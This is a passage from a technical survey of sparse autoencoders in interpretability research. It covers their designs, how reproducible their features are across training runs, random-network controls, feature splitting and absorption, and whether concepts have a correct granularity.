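SAE designs differ mainly in the sparsifying step. Suppose four latents have the scores 3.0, 2.1, 0.4 and −1.2. A ReLU keeps the three positive scores, and only the penalty discourages small ones like 0.4. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores, which are 3.0 and 2.1 when $k = 2$, and needs no penalty. JumpReLU keeps scores above a threshold it learns for each latent, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a batch of inputs, which lets a complicated input use more latents than a simple one.

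The latents come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting passages that activate it strongly and asking a language model what these have in common. They then test the resulting explanation on other passages. In "detection", a language model uses the explanation to pick out the passages that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it uses the explanation to judge whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. A high score means that the explanation predicts when the latent is active, but it doesn't show that the network uses the latent.

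### The same problem with other constraints

ACE, which clusters segments of images, seems to have little in common with an autoencoder. But Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write both as one problem, which is to choose a dictionary and codes that minimise

$$\sum_n \|z_n - Dc_n\|^2$$

over all inputs $n$. Two other methods for image networks, ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023), also fit this form. Costa and Tolooshams likewise describe all three as dictionary learning. What differs is the constraint on the codes and directions.

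The sixteen coloured shapes show how much the constraint matters. Suppose that each of the eight neurons has the value 1 if its colour or shape is present and 0 otherwise. We can then work out what each method would return:

| Method, as Fel and colleagues classify it | Constraint | Result for the coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (k-means clustering) | Exactly one active concept, at strength 1 | With sixteen clusters, the combinations, such as "red triangle" |
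| ICE (principal component analysis) | Directions at right angles | After subtraction of the average, six directions that explain equal variance, so any rotation of them fits, including mixtures of colour and shape |
| CRAFT (non-negative matrix factorisation) | No negative numbers in the codes or directions | With eight directions, the four colours and four shapes |
| SAE | A small network computes the code, with at most $K$ active latents | With $K = 1$ and sixteen latents, the combinations; with $K = 2$ and eight latents, colours and shapes can fit, but their exact directions are not fixed |

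CRAFT's non-negativity constraint gives the most natural answer here because the neurons' activations are non-negative and each neuron has one meaning. However, CRAFT can't handle layers with negative activations.

SAEs became popular largely because, like other neural networks, they learn from small batches of data and so can be trained on very large datasets. They also reconstruct activations well. On the vision model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries of 2,000 concepts at the same sparsity. A TopK SAE explained 89.5% of the variance, while two adapted forms of non-negative factorisation explained 67% and 55%.

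In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs on a small transformer. Korznikov and colleagues credit this work and a parallel project with finding latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. Many researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list all of a model's features, which assumes that there is one correct list. A complete list might make it possible to check that a model will never lie.

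### Two runs, two lists

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether there is one list by changing only the random numbers from which training starts. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M and the same text in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner, which is an angle of about 45 degrees or less. In hundreds of dimensions, two random directions almost never come that close.

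The SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%. The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it.

Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for detection. Its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A network may have more features than an SAE has latents, in which case each run would find a different selection of them.

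The figures allow a rough check of this defence. If all features were equally likely to be found, an overlap of 42% would give each latent a 58% chance of being absent from any one other run. About 1% of latents ($0.58^8$) would then be absent from all eight other runs, far fewer than the 35% that were. Some features must therefore be much more likely to be found than others. The figures would fit if about 38% of the latents turned up every time and each run filled its remaining places from a pool of roughly 290,000 features, nine times the size of the dictionary. A network might have that many features, but the figures would fit equally well if the pool consisted of arbitrary mixtures.

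In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent recurs. With TopK and 64 active latents, 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%. They matched latents by decoder direction alone, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those for Pythia. The share of rarely recurring latents fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

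The two groups of latents differed in content. Explanations of the rarely recurring latents mentioned a substring, such as a fragment of a word, in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the stable ones. The rarely recurring latents also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. When the researchers deleted latents from the code and fed the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2, deleting rarely recurring latents made its predictions only modestly worse, even though the researchers deleted four times as many of them as of the stable ones. This more than compensated for the stable latents being active about 2.4 times as often.

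Agreement between runs doesn't show that a dictionary is right, because a researcher could get perfect agreement by using the same random seed for every run. Fel and colleagues propose a more substantial remedy, the archetypal SAE, in which each direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. To make this practical, they average over 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the activations. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from its average. On DINOv2, the average similarity of paired directions was 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.93 for the relaxed version, with explained variance at about 89% for both.

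Part of this gain may come from the starting point. In their published code, the directions begin as the cluster centres themselves, so two runs that share the centres also start from the same dictionary. Two other tests bear more directly on whether the dictionary is right:

- *Classification directions.* The last layer of an image classifier has a known direction for each class. In ResNet50, the best match in an ordinary SAE's dictionary had an average similarity of 0.31 to these directions, and the best match in the relaxed archetypal SAE's had 0.62.
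- *Collages.* The researchers made pictures from four objects at a time and trained SAEs with one latent for each possible object. On DINOv2, a single latent indicated whether an object was present with 81% accuracy for the ordinary SAE and 94% for the relaxed archetypal one. The lower figure is less impressive than it looks. If there are 20 possible objects, a latent that is never active is already right 80% of the time.

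### Controls with nothing learned

If an SAE finds the concepts that a network has learned, it should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each SAE they sampled 100 latents, had a language model explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

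In the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. As a control, the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred. The scores then fell nearly to chance. A network with random weights therefore produces good explanations only if it receives words in a consistent form.

A likely reason is that text is sparse, since any particular word is absent from most positions. A random network scrambles the vector for "Tuesday" in the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for it, and "the word Tuesday" is then a correct explanation. But this explanation describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. The latents did differ in that those from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random copies, they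 still responded to one token or a few.

The results also depend on model size. For the smallest Pythia models, explanations of latents from random copies scored noticeably lower than those from the trained models, and Anthropic's 2023 study had distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs found something the model learned. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

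Recurrence distinguishes trained from random networks better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many explanations still scored well. The drop is a little surprising if a random network mainly passes on the identity of words, since every run sees the same words.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE. In one control, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder. In a third, they allowed each direction to move, but only while its similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The controls scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs on standard tests:

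| Test | Controls | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labels from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third control still lets directions move toward features, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature typically has a similarity of about 0.1. Turning that direction 37 degrees toward the feature can raise the similarity to nearly 0.7, roughly the threshold at which other studies count two latents as the same. Good results from this control therefore don't show that the learned directions are irrelevant, although the other two controls don't have this problem.

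The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial activations in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE also had 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so recovery was possible. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three of them, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered between 7 and 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

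This counts against the defence that each run selects from a larger set of real features. That defence requires unshared latents to be real features that the other run missed. In the artificial data, the dictionary was large enough for every feature, yet in three of the four designs most latents were not close to a distinct feature. They were duplicates or mixtures, or matched nothing.

### Comparing latents with human concepts

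If a network has learned a concept that people also use, a good dictionary should probably contain it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) checked this for SAEs trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. The study used photographs of birds, labelled with features such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes, labelled with the objects in them. For each label, it searched for a set of up to three latents such that at least one was active when the label applied and none was active otherwise.

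As with concept activation vectors, a latent could match a label well by detecting something that often occurs with it. For example, a latent that matches "striped belly" might detect a species that usually has one. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as replacing a plain breast with a spotted one, while keeping its pose and background the same. A latent for spots should switch on after this edit, but a latent for a species should not. For the scenes, they removed one kind of object.

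Trained SAEs clearly passed both tests when compared with untrained ones, whose latents hardly responded to the edits. This is better evidence than an explanation score, because the measure distinguishes a trained SAE from an untrained one. But on the bird labels, every design fell well short of a linear probe trained on the same activations, so the SAEs had isolated only part of the available information.

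Larger dictionaries did not always help. On the bird photographs, TopK SAE latents matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary makes it easier to find a latent that matches a label for the wrong reason. Changing the dictionary size can also split or absorb concepts, which raises the question of how fine-grained a concept should be.

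Like Network Dissection, these tests count only the concepts that annotators labeled, although SAEs were supposed to make a predefined list of concepts unnecessary.

A simpler claim is that latents separate concepts better than the model's own coordinates do. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in Gemma-2-2B. For each coordinate or latent, the paper measures the distribution of its activations for each concept in a set, such as four parts of speech. It then scores how well the distributions are separated, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. For parts of speech, the average score rose from 0.343 for the model's coordinates to 0.539 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.600 for one with about 65,000. The average also rose for news topics, emotions, types of encyclopedia entry and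 named entities.

This comparison has two problems. First, Fereidouni and colleagues call the model's coordinates "neurons", but they are coordinates of the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, where the architecture gives less reason to expect each coordinate to have its own meaning. Second, a latent that is active for only one of the concepts automatically scores 1, which can easily happen because latents are rarely active. If 39% of latents scored 1 for this reason and the rest separated parts of speech no better than the model's coordinates, the average would already be 0.600.

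Their other measure does not depend on this rule. They took the 80 most active coordinates or latents for each part of speech and calculated the share common to all four. This share fell from about 38% in the base model to about 18% in the smaller SAE. SAEs therefore seem to reduce the mixing of concepts, but many of their most active latents still respond to both nouns and verbs.

### What each design can find

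All these tests compare SAEs with a standard such as another run, a random network or human labels. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses which concepts an SAE could find in principle. The analysis starts from the region of activation space where a latent is active. The latent has a single meaning only if this region contains the inputs with one concept and excludes all others.

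A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the activations exceeds some value, which means everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can't always respond to a single cluster of points. If one cluster in two dimensions is surrounded by several others, any straight line with the central cluster on its active side also has some of the outer clusters on that side, so no latent of this kind can respond to the central cluster alone.

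Hindupur and colleagues ran this experiment with artificial clusters and used the F1 score to measure how well each latent matched a cluster. The score is 1 only if the latent is active for every point in the cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster far from the centre but at most 0.5 for one near it. Adding more latents would not remove this limit, because each has a flat boundary.

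TopK latents compete, so their regions are more flexible, but TopK uses the same number of latents for every input. The researchers tested this with five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. A value of $k$ that suits the smallest cluster is therefore far too low for the largest.

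They then designed an SAE without these two limits. SpaDE gives each latent a reference point and activates the latents whose points are closest to the input, and the number it activates can vary. It scored 1 for both the central and the outer cluster. On DINOv2 activations for ten classes of photograph, its latents also best matched individual classes, with perfect scores for a few, such as French horns. But SpaDE assumes that concepts occupy separate regions, and it can split one concept into too many pieces. The researchers also tested only concepts that exclude one another, unlike "red" and "triangle", which can both apply to the same object.

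SpaDE treats a concept as a place in activation space, not a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes these as different definitions of a concept, and the choice between them matters for concepts that lie along a curve.

This analysis limits what we can learn from agreement between runs. ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable of the designs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, with 81% of their latents stable and almost none recurring only rarely. But if a layer represented a concept as a central cluster, every ReLU SAE would miss it, however well the runs agreed. ReLU SAEs also explained less of the variance (83%) than TopK SAEs with about as many active latents (89%).

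### Missing features, different axes or artefacts

A latent that appears in only one of two runs may be a real feature that the other run missed, an arbitrary axis within a real subspace, or an artefact of the method. Gerasimov and colleagues provide evidence that some are arbitrary axes. In artificial data with 32 dimensions, they placed 80 features in generic directions and 20 in a single plane. The generic features recurred in almost every run, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. All runs found the plane, but they split it along different directions.

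In GPT-2, the rarely recurring latents also occupied similar subspaces from run to run, which we would not expect from noise. However, these subspaces were large, spanning around 60% of the layer's dimensions by the researchers' measure. Even a random subspace of that size contains about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if the subspaces were planes. The researchers say that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

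If arbitrary axes are the explanation, two dictionaries can contain the same information without containing the same concepts. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between whether one model's concepts can be used to reconstruct another model's activations and whether the two models' concepts match one to one. They found that training for either property did not reliably produce the other.

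A dictionary can also be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as a complete list of the features the model uses. Someone who wants to detect requests for legal advice needs one latent that does so reliably, whether or not another run would have found it. Uniqueness does matter for negative claims. The lack of a deception latent in one SAE is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, since another run might have found one.

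Several experiments could help distinguish the three explanations. To test for missing features, a researcher could add the unshared latents of one SAE to the dictionary of another. If these latents are real features, the combined dictionary should reconstruct new activations with fewer active latents than a dictionary of the same size padded with random mixtures of existing directions. If they are only different axes for the same subspace, the two dictionaries should perform about equally well. Hundreds of further runs would also help, because a real feature from a finite pool should eventually reappear in the same direction, whereas nothing fixes the direction of an arbitrary axis.

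Detecting artefacts requires a different comparison, between the trained network and one with random weights. A latent that appears in both doesn't reflect anything the network learned, even if its explanation is perfect. A latent would be hard to dismiss as an artefact if it appeared only in the trained network, recurred across SAE designs with different assumptions, and responded correctly when an image or text changed in a single respect. Researchers have run each of these checks, but mostly on different models and with averages over many latents, so the results don't show whether the same latents pass all of them.

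## How fine-grained a concept is

The size of a dictionary affects which concepts appear in it, as a larger version of the coloured shapes example shows. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes, each with its own direction, and all 20 directions are at right angles to each other. A picture's activations are the sum of its colour direction and its shape direction. Two dictionaries reproduce these activations exactly. One lists the 20 attributes, so a blue square activates both "blue" and "square". The other lists the 100 combinations, so a blue square activates only "blue square".

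Whether an SAE represents "blue square" as one concept or two depends on its sparsity penalty, which differs between dictionaries. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular unit vectors, their sum has length $\sqrt{2}$. A single latent pointing along the sum therefore needs an activation of only about 1.41, while separate latents for the two attributes need 1 each, for a total of 2. A penalty on the sum of activations favors the single latent.

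| Dictionary | Directions | Active per picture | Total strength per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Combinations | 100 | 1 | 1.41 |

An SAE with 100 latents therefore has a lower loss if its latents represent combinations. With 20 latents, the loss is lower if they represent attributes, because 20 combinations would match only a fifth of the pictures. With between 20 and 100 latents, the SAE can keep the attributes and use each spare latent for one combination. If all combinations are equally common, each spare latent lowers the average total strength by about 0.006. The list of concepts changes gradually with the size of the dictionary, although the layer stays the same.

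Counting active latents makes the combinations look simpler than they are, because it ignores how many latents there are to choose from. Picking one item out of 100 takes 6.6 bits of information. Picking one colour out of ten and one shape out of ten takes 3.3 bits each, for the same total. The attributes also work better for new pictures. If the training data contained no purple hexagons, the attribute dictionary could still represent one. A dictionary of the other 99 combinations could do so only by giving a latent a negative strength, for example as "purple square" plus "red hexagon" minus "red square". This is a good reason to prefer the attributes, but the training objective doesn't account for it.

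### Splitting

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same layer, several narrow latents often replace a broad one, an effect called feature splitting. In Anthropic's 2023 study, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three base64 latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

A split alone is weak evidence that the network has the finer concepts. It may reflect a distinction the network makes, but Shi and colleagues point out that the training objective can favour splitting even when the features behind the data have no finer level.

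Splitting doesn't have to be a problem. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found an SAE with one latent for words and word fragments starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They note that one latent or two may be more useful, depending on the context. To detect such splits, they train a probe on the $k$ most useful latents and then on $k+1$. If the F1 score rises by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of the split. By this measure, sparser SAEs split more.

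### Absorption

A general latent can also stay in the dictionary but stop responding to some of its cases. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that may come to respond to every female name except Lily if another latent specialises in "Lily". Chanin and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption".

They reproduced it with four artificial features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, with feature 0 active on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%. The latent for feature 0 was now inactive whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both directions. As with the blue square, the total strength on inputs with both features falls from 2 to 1.41, which lowers the average for these two latents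 from 0.30 to 0.27. This doesn't require any spare latents in the dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a task with known answers. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words paired with their first letters and had it name the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at that word and found the SAE latent most closely aligned with the probe. None of the SAEs matched the probes' accuracy.

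In one SAE, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but was silent on the word "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the second latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe. The "short" latent therefore carried the information that the word starts with S, in place of the first latent.

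Their measure, the absorption rate, is the number of absorbed words and fragments divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. One counts as absorbed if it meets four conditions:

- The probe identifies its first letter correctly.
- None of the letter's own latents is active, including any it has split into.
- Setting one other latent to zero lowers the model's score for the correct letter by at least 1.0 more than doing the same to any other latent.
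- That latent's direction has a similarity of more than 0.025 to the probe's.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and Shi and colleagues report a highest average of about 0.35. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed part or where the letter's own latent is still weakly active. It also relies on a human label, so it can show that a latent departs from "starts with S" but not that it departs from a concept the model uses.

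Absorption is easy to overlook because researchers usually interpret a latent from the examples that activate it most, which don't include the cases where it fails to activate. It matters most when a researcher needs to catch every instance of a concept. For example, a latent that seems to detect deception might not activate on the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

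Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger SAE comes closer to one correct list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2, and two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

SAE stitching tests for completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and the combined SAE counts it twice, so the new latent can replace similar latents but not be added alongside them. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the latents by direction. In GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if its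 similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activate it, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, but the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was missing information, so its concepts were not just coarser versions of those in the larger one.

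The 0.7 rule can misclassify combinations. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles, "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so the rule narrowly counts it as a reworking of known latents. A combination of three such attributes, such as "large blue square", has a similarity of only 0.58 to each and would count as novel, although it adds nothing beyond the three attributes. But combinations are unlikely to explain most of the 657, because the pattern of errors for "make sure" also held on average across all of them.

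To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of the first. The meta-SAE reconstructs each of these from about four of its own 2,304 directions, called meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The Android operating system latent divided into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

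Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Large dictionaries therefore seem to contain many latents that combine concepts smaller dictionaries represent separately.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latent directions. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so what distinguishes Einstein from Planck may lie partly in the unexplained 45%. The result also doesn't show that the meta-latents are the smallest units, because an SAE is trained to decompose its inputs sparsely, whatever they are. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

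### Why the objective leads to splitting and absorption

These experiments leave open whether better training could prevent splitting and absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that in an optimal dictionary, no latent can be active only when another one is. Because every labrador is a dog, "labrador" and "dog" cannot both appear as ordinary latents.

For two latents, the condition is simple. Let $c_2$ be the strength of "labrador", $\bar{c}_2$ its average over all inputs, and $\theta$ the angle between the directions of "dog" and "labrador". In an optimal dictionary, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that

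$$\frac{c_2 - \bar{c}_2}{\bar{c}_2}$$

takes on inputs where "dog" is inactive. If the two latents were independent, $c_2$ would sometimes be zero on those inputs, which gives $-1$, and sometimes well above its average, which gives 1 or more. Every angle would then satisfy the condition. But "labrador" is always zero when "dog" is inactive, so the only value is $-1$. This requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means that the two directions are identical. If they differ at all, a small change to the dictionary lowers the loss.

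Splitting and absorption are two ways to meet the condition. In splitting, "labrador", "poodle" and the other breeds replace "dog", and no two of them apply to the same animal. In absorption, "dog" remains but comes to mean "any dog whose breed has no latent". Both turn a hierarchy into categories that exclude one another, so Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on a layer of GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The same SAE did violate it when given French or German Wikipedia, computer code, or activations from other layers. The SAE therefore matches the theory's prediction on the kind of text it was trained on. We would learn little about the network from a lack of hierarchy in the SAE's dictionary, because an optimal dictionary would have none in any case.

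Splitting also has no natural end point. If an input activates two latents, a new latent that points straight at the input can reconstruct it with less total strength. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for every ray of data, a line along which inputs differ only in strength. In the colour example that happens at 100 latents, but real text has far more rays. The penalty sets a limit, because new latents stop helping once every input's reconstruction error is small enough. An SAE that keeps growing will therefore split concepts past their correct smallest units, if such units exist.

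The theorem assumes an ideal encoder and covers dictionaries trained with a penalty on total strength. Real SAEs are more constrained, but other penalties have a similar effect. *C²R* (2026) proves that, for pairs of latents, TopK also favours splitting and absorption, and proposes an additional penalty that compares inputs with one another.

### Keeping general and specific concepts together

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the objective so that general and specific latents can coexist. It arranges its latents in nested groups. The first group might contain 20 latents, the second those 20 plus 80 more, and so on. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups, so the smallest group has to reconstruct the activations as well as it can on its own.

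In the colour example, the first 20 latents work best as attributes, because 20 combinations would leave most pictures without a match. For absorption, suppose "dog" is in the first group, "labrador" is only in the second, and their directions are at right angles. If "dog" is inactive on labradors, the first group reconstructs nothing on those inputs, and its squared error is 2. If "dog" is active, the error is 1. Absorption reduces total strength by 0.59, which lowers the penalty by $0.59\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Keeping "dog" active is therefore better whenever $\lambda$ is below about 1.7, which is far above the 0.00003 that Chanin and colleagues used in their artificial example.

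One drawback is that the general latent includes a little of the specific concept. The first group has no latent for labradors, so it can reduce its error by tilting its "dog" direction slightly towards "labrador". If a fifth of the dogs are labradors, the best single direction for the first group alone is about 13 degrees away from the true "dog" direction. The researcher also chooses the group sizes, so the method can keep several levels of detail but doesn't determine which levels are right.

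### Concepts as sets of words

Matryoshka SAEs are built on the assumption that a network's general and specific concepts fit together roughly as ours do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested how well human concept hierarchies match those of SAEs. They define a concept as a set of inputs. "Starts with S" is the set of words and fragments that start with S, and a latent's concept is the set of inputs that activate it. Because both are sets of inputs, the same measure can compare human concepts with those of an SAE.

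They order the latents by inclusion, placing one latent below another if at least 70% of the items that activate it also activate the other. The latents and their overlaps form a lattice, an ordering in which any two sets have a largest set below both and a smallest set above both. "Blue square" is the overlap of "blue" and "square", whether or not it has its own latent. This removes the need to choose between attributes and combinations, but $d$ latents can have up to $2^d$ overlaps, and the lattice doesn't show which of them should count as concepts.

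Zhang and colleagues applied this to 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and about 169,000 words and fragments from the first-letter task. For each letter, they looked for the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of the letter's items. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter, and most were too broad. For example, the latent for B also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Its concept is closer to "has a B near the start", which English has no word for.

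The SAEs rarely preserved human hierarchies of concepts. Everything that starts with "st" also starts with "s", but only 0.8% of such nested pairs remained nested in the SAEs. In 39% of cases, both concepts led to the same latent, and in another 29%, neither latent contained the other. In one SAE, the latents for T and W both respond to letters near the start, so the most specific latent for "tw" was the one for W, which is smaller.

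The other direction worked better. When the upper latent was active on less than 1% of the items, the lower latent's concept was a kind of the upper one's in 70% of cases. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN lay under one for news media. But only a minority of latents lay under one that specific. Of the latents that lay under any other, 87% lay under a broad one.

Absorption can also involve two concepts that overlap without either containing the other. In one SAE, the latent for S missed 682 items that start with S, and a latent for the letters "st" had absorbed 306 of them. But the "st" latent also responds to "estanding" and "isStatic", and only 56% of its items start with S. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.99% of the 7,067 absorbing latents were unordered with respect to the letter's own latent, meaning that neither contained the other. This figure is partly automatic, because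 absorption requires the letter's latent to be inactive where the other is active. Stronger evidence is that about half of the absorbing latents' items did not start with the letter.

The number of latents active on each input also matters. In the largest TopK SAEs, with 40 active latents, a specific latent was active without the general one on 35% of a letter's items. With 160, the general latent was active 91% of the time that a specific one was. With 640, a typical letter's latent responded to at least half of the items for about nine different letters. By changing only this setting, a researcher could report absorption at 40, a neat hierarchy at 160 or polysemantic latents at 640.

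### Describing what two latents share

If finer concepts are overlaps, we should be able to describe the overlaps. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict. They had a language model write a short rule describing what each pair shared, then tested the rules on new items. Only 31% of the rules had an F1 score above 0.7.

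Some of the successes were real combinations. For example, one latent responds to names from the ancient world, another responds to words for outdated things, and their overlap contains words such as "fossil" and "antiquity". In seven cases, the overlap was a clear concept even though the language model identified nothing in common between the two latents. The parts that belonged to only one latent of a pair were much harder to describe, and rules succeeded in 1 to 4% of cases.

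Rules that describe shared parts fail for at least two reasons. Some shared parts have no visible theme, even when the latents are active together 18 times as often as expected by chance. Other rules name a real theme but are too broad. One rule was "farming terms", but the most specific latent for the words it accepted was a large one for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Even for the 37 successful rules, the shared part contained on average only 41% of the items the rule accepted.

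The usual tests hide this problem because they use similar numbers of items from inside and outside the shared part. Suppose the shared part contains 100 of 30,000 items, and a rule accepts 90% of them and 2% of the rest. On a balanced sample, its F1 score is 0.94. On the full list, it accepts 90 correct items and 598 wrong ones, so its F1 score falls to 0.23. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop in a rule for the letter B, from 0.93 on a sample to 0.55 on the full vocabulary. The 31% also comes from samples, so it may be too generous.

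### Whether there is a correct smallest unit

These results are compatible with two positions. The first is that networks do have smallest units, and SAEs miss them because of their training objective. The attribute dictionary supports this view, since it needs only 20 directions and can represent combinations that never occurred in training. A network that has to handle new combinations would benefit from representing the parts separately. Dorrell's theorem doesn't contradict this view, because it concerns what the method finds, not what the network contains. Some researchers are still looking for such units. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) bases its assessment of SAEs on what it calls an "atomic interpretable unit".

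The second position is that the right level of detail depends on the question. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Someone who wants to filter base64 text needs only one latent for it, while someone who studies how a model decodes it may need separate latents for letters and digits. Everyday language doesn't determine the right level of detail either. Persian has one word, "taarof", for a kind of ritual politeness that takes a phrase to describe in English, but this hardly makes it one concept for Persian speakers and several for English speakers.

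The second position is safer for now, because no method has produced a list of concepts that stays the same as the dictionary grows. But some dictionaries are still better than others. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" is neither a coarser nor a finer version of "starts with S", and it would be useful for few questions. A researcher who chooses the level of detail to suit the task still needs to check that the latents cover the cases their labels describe.

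The first position would gain support if one level of detail kept reappearing as dictionaries grew, and more support if the units at that level also predicted how the network handles combinations it has never seen. In the colour example, a network that has never seen a purple hexagon but correctly treats it as both purple and a hexagon probably represents the two attributes separately. A network that recognises every familiar combination but fails on purple hexagons may well represent "blue square" as a single concept.

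## Concepts that need more than one direction

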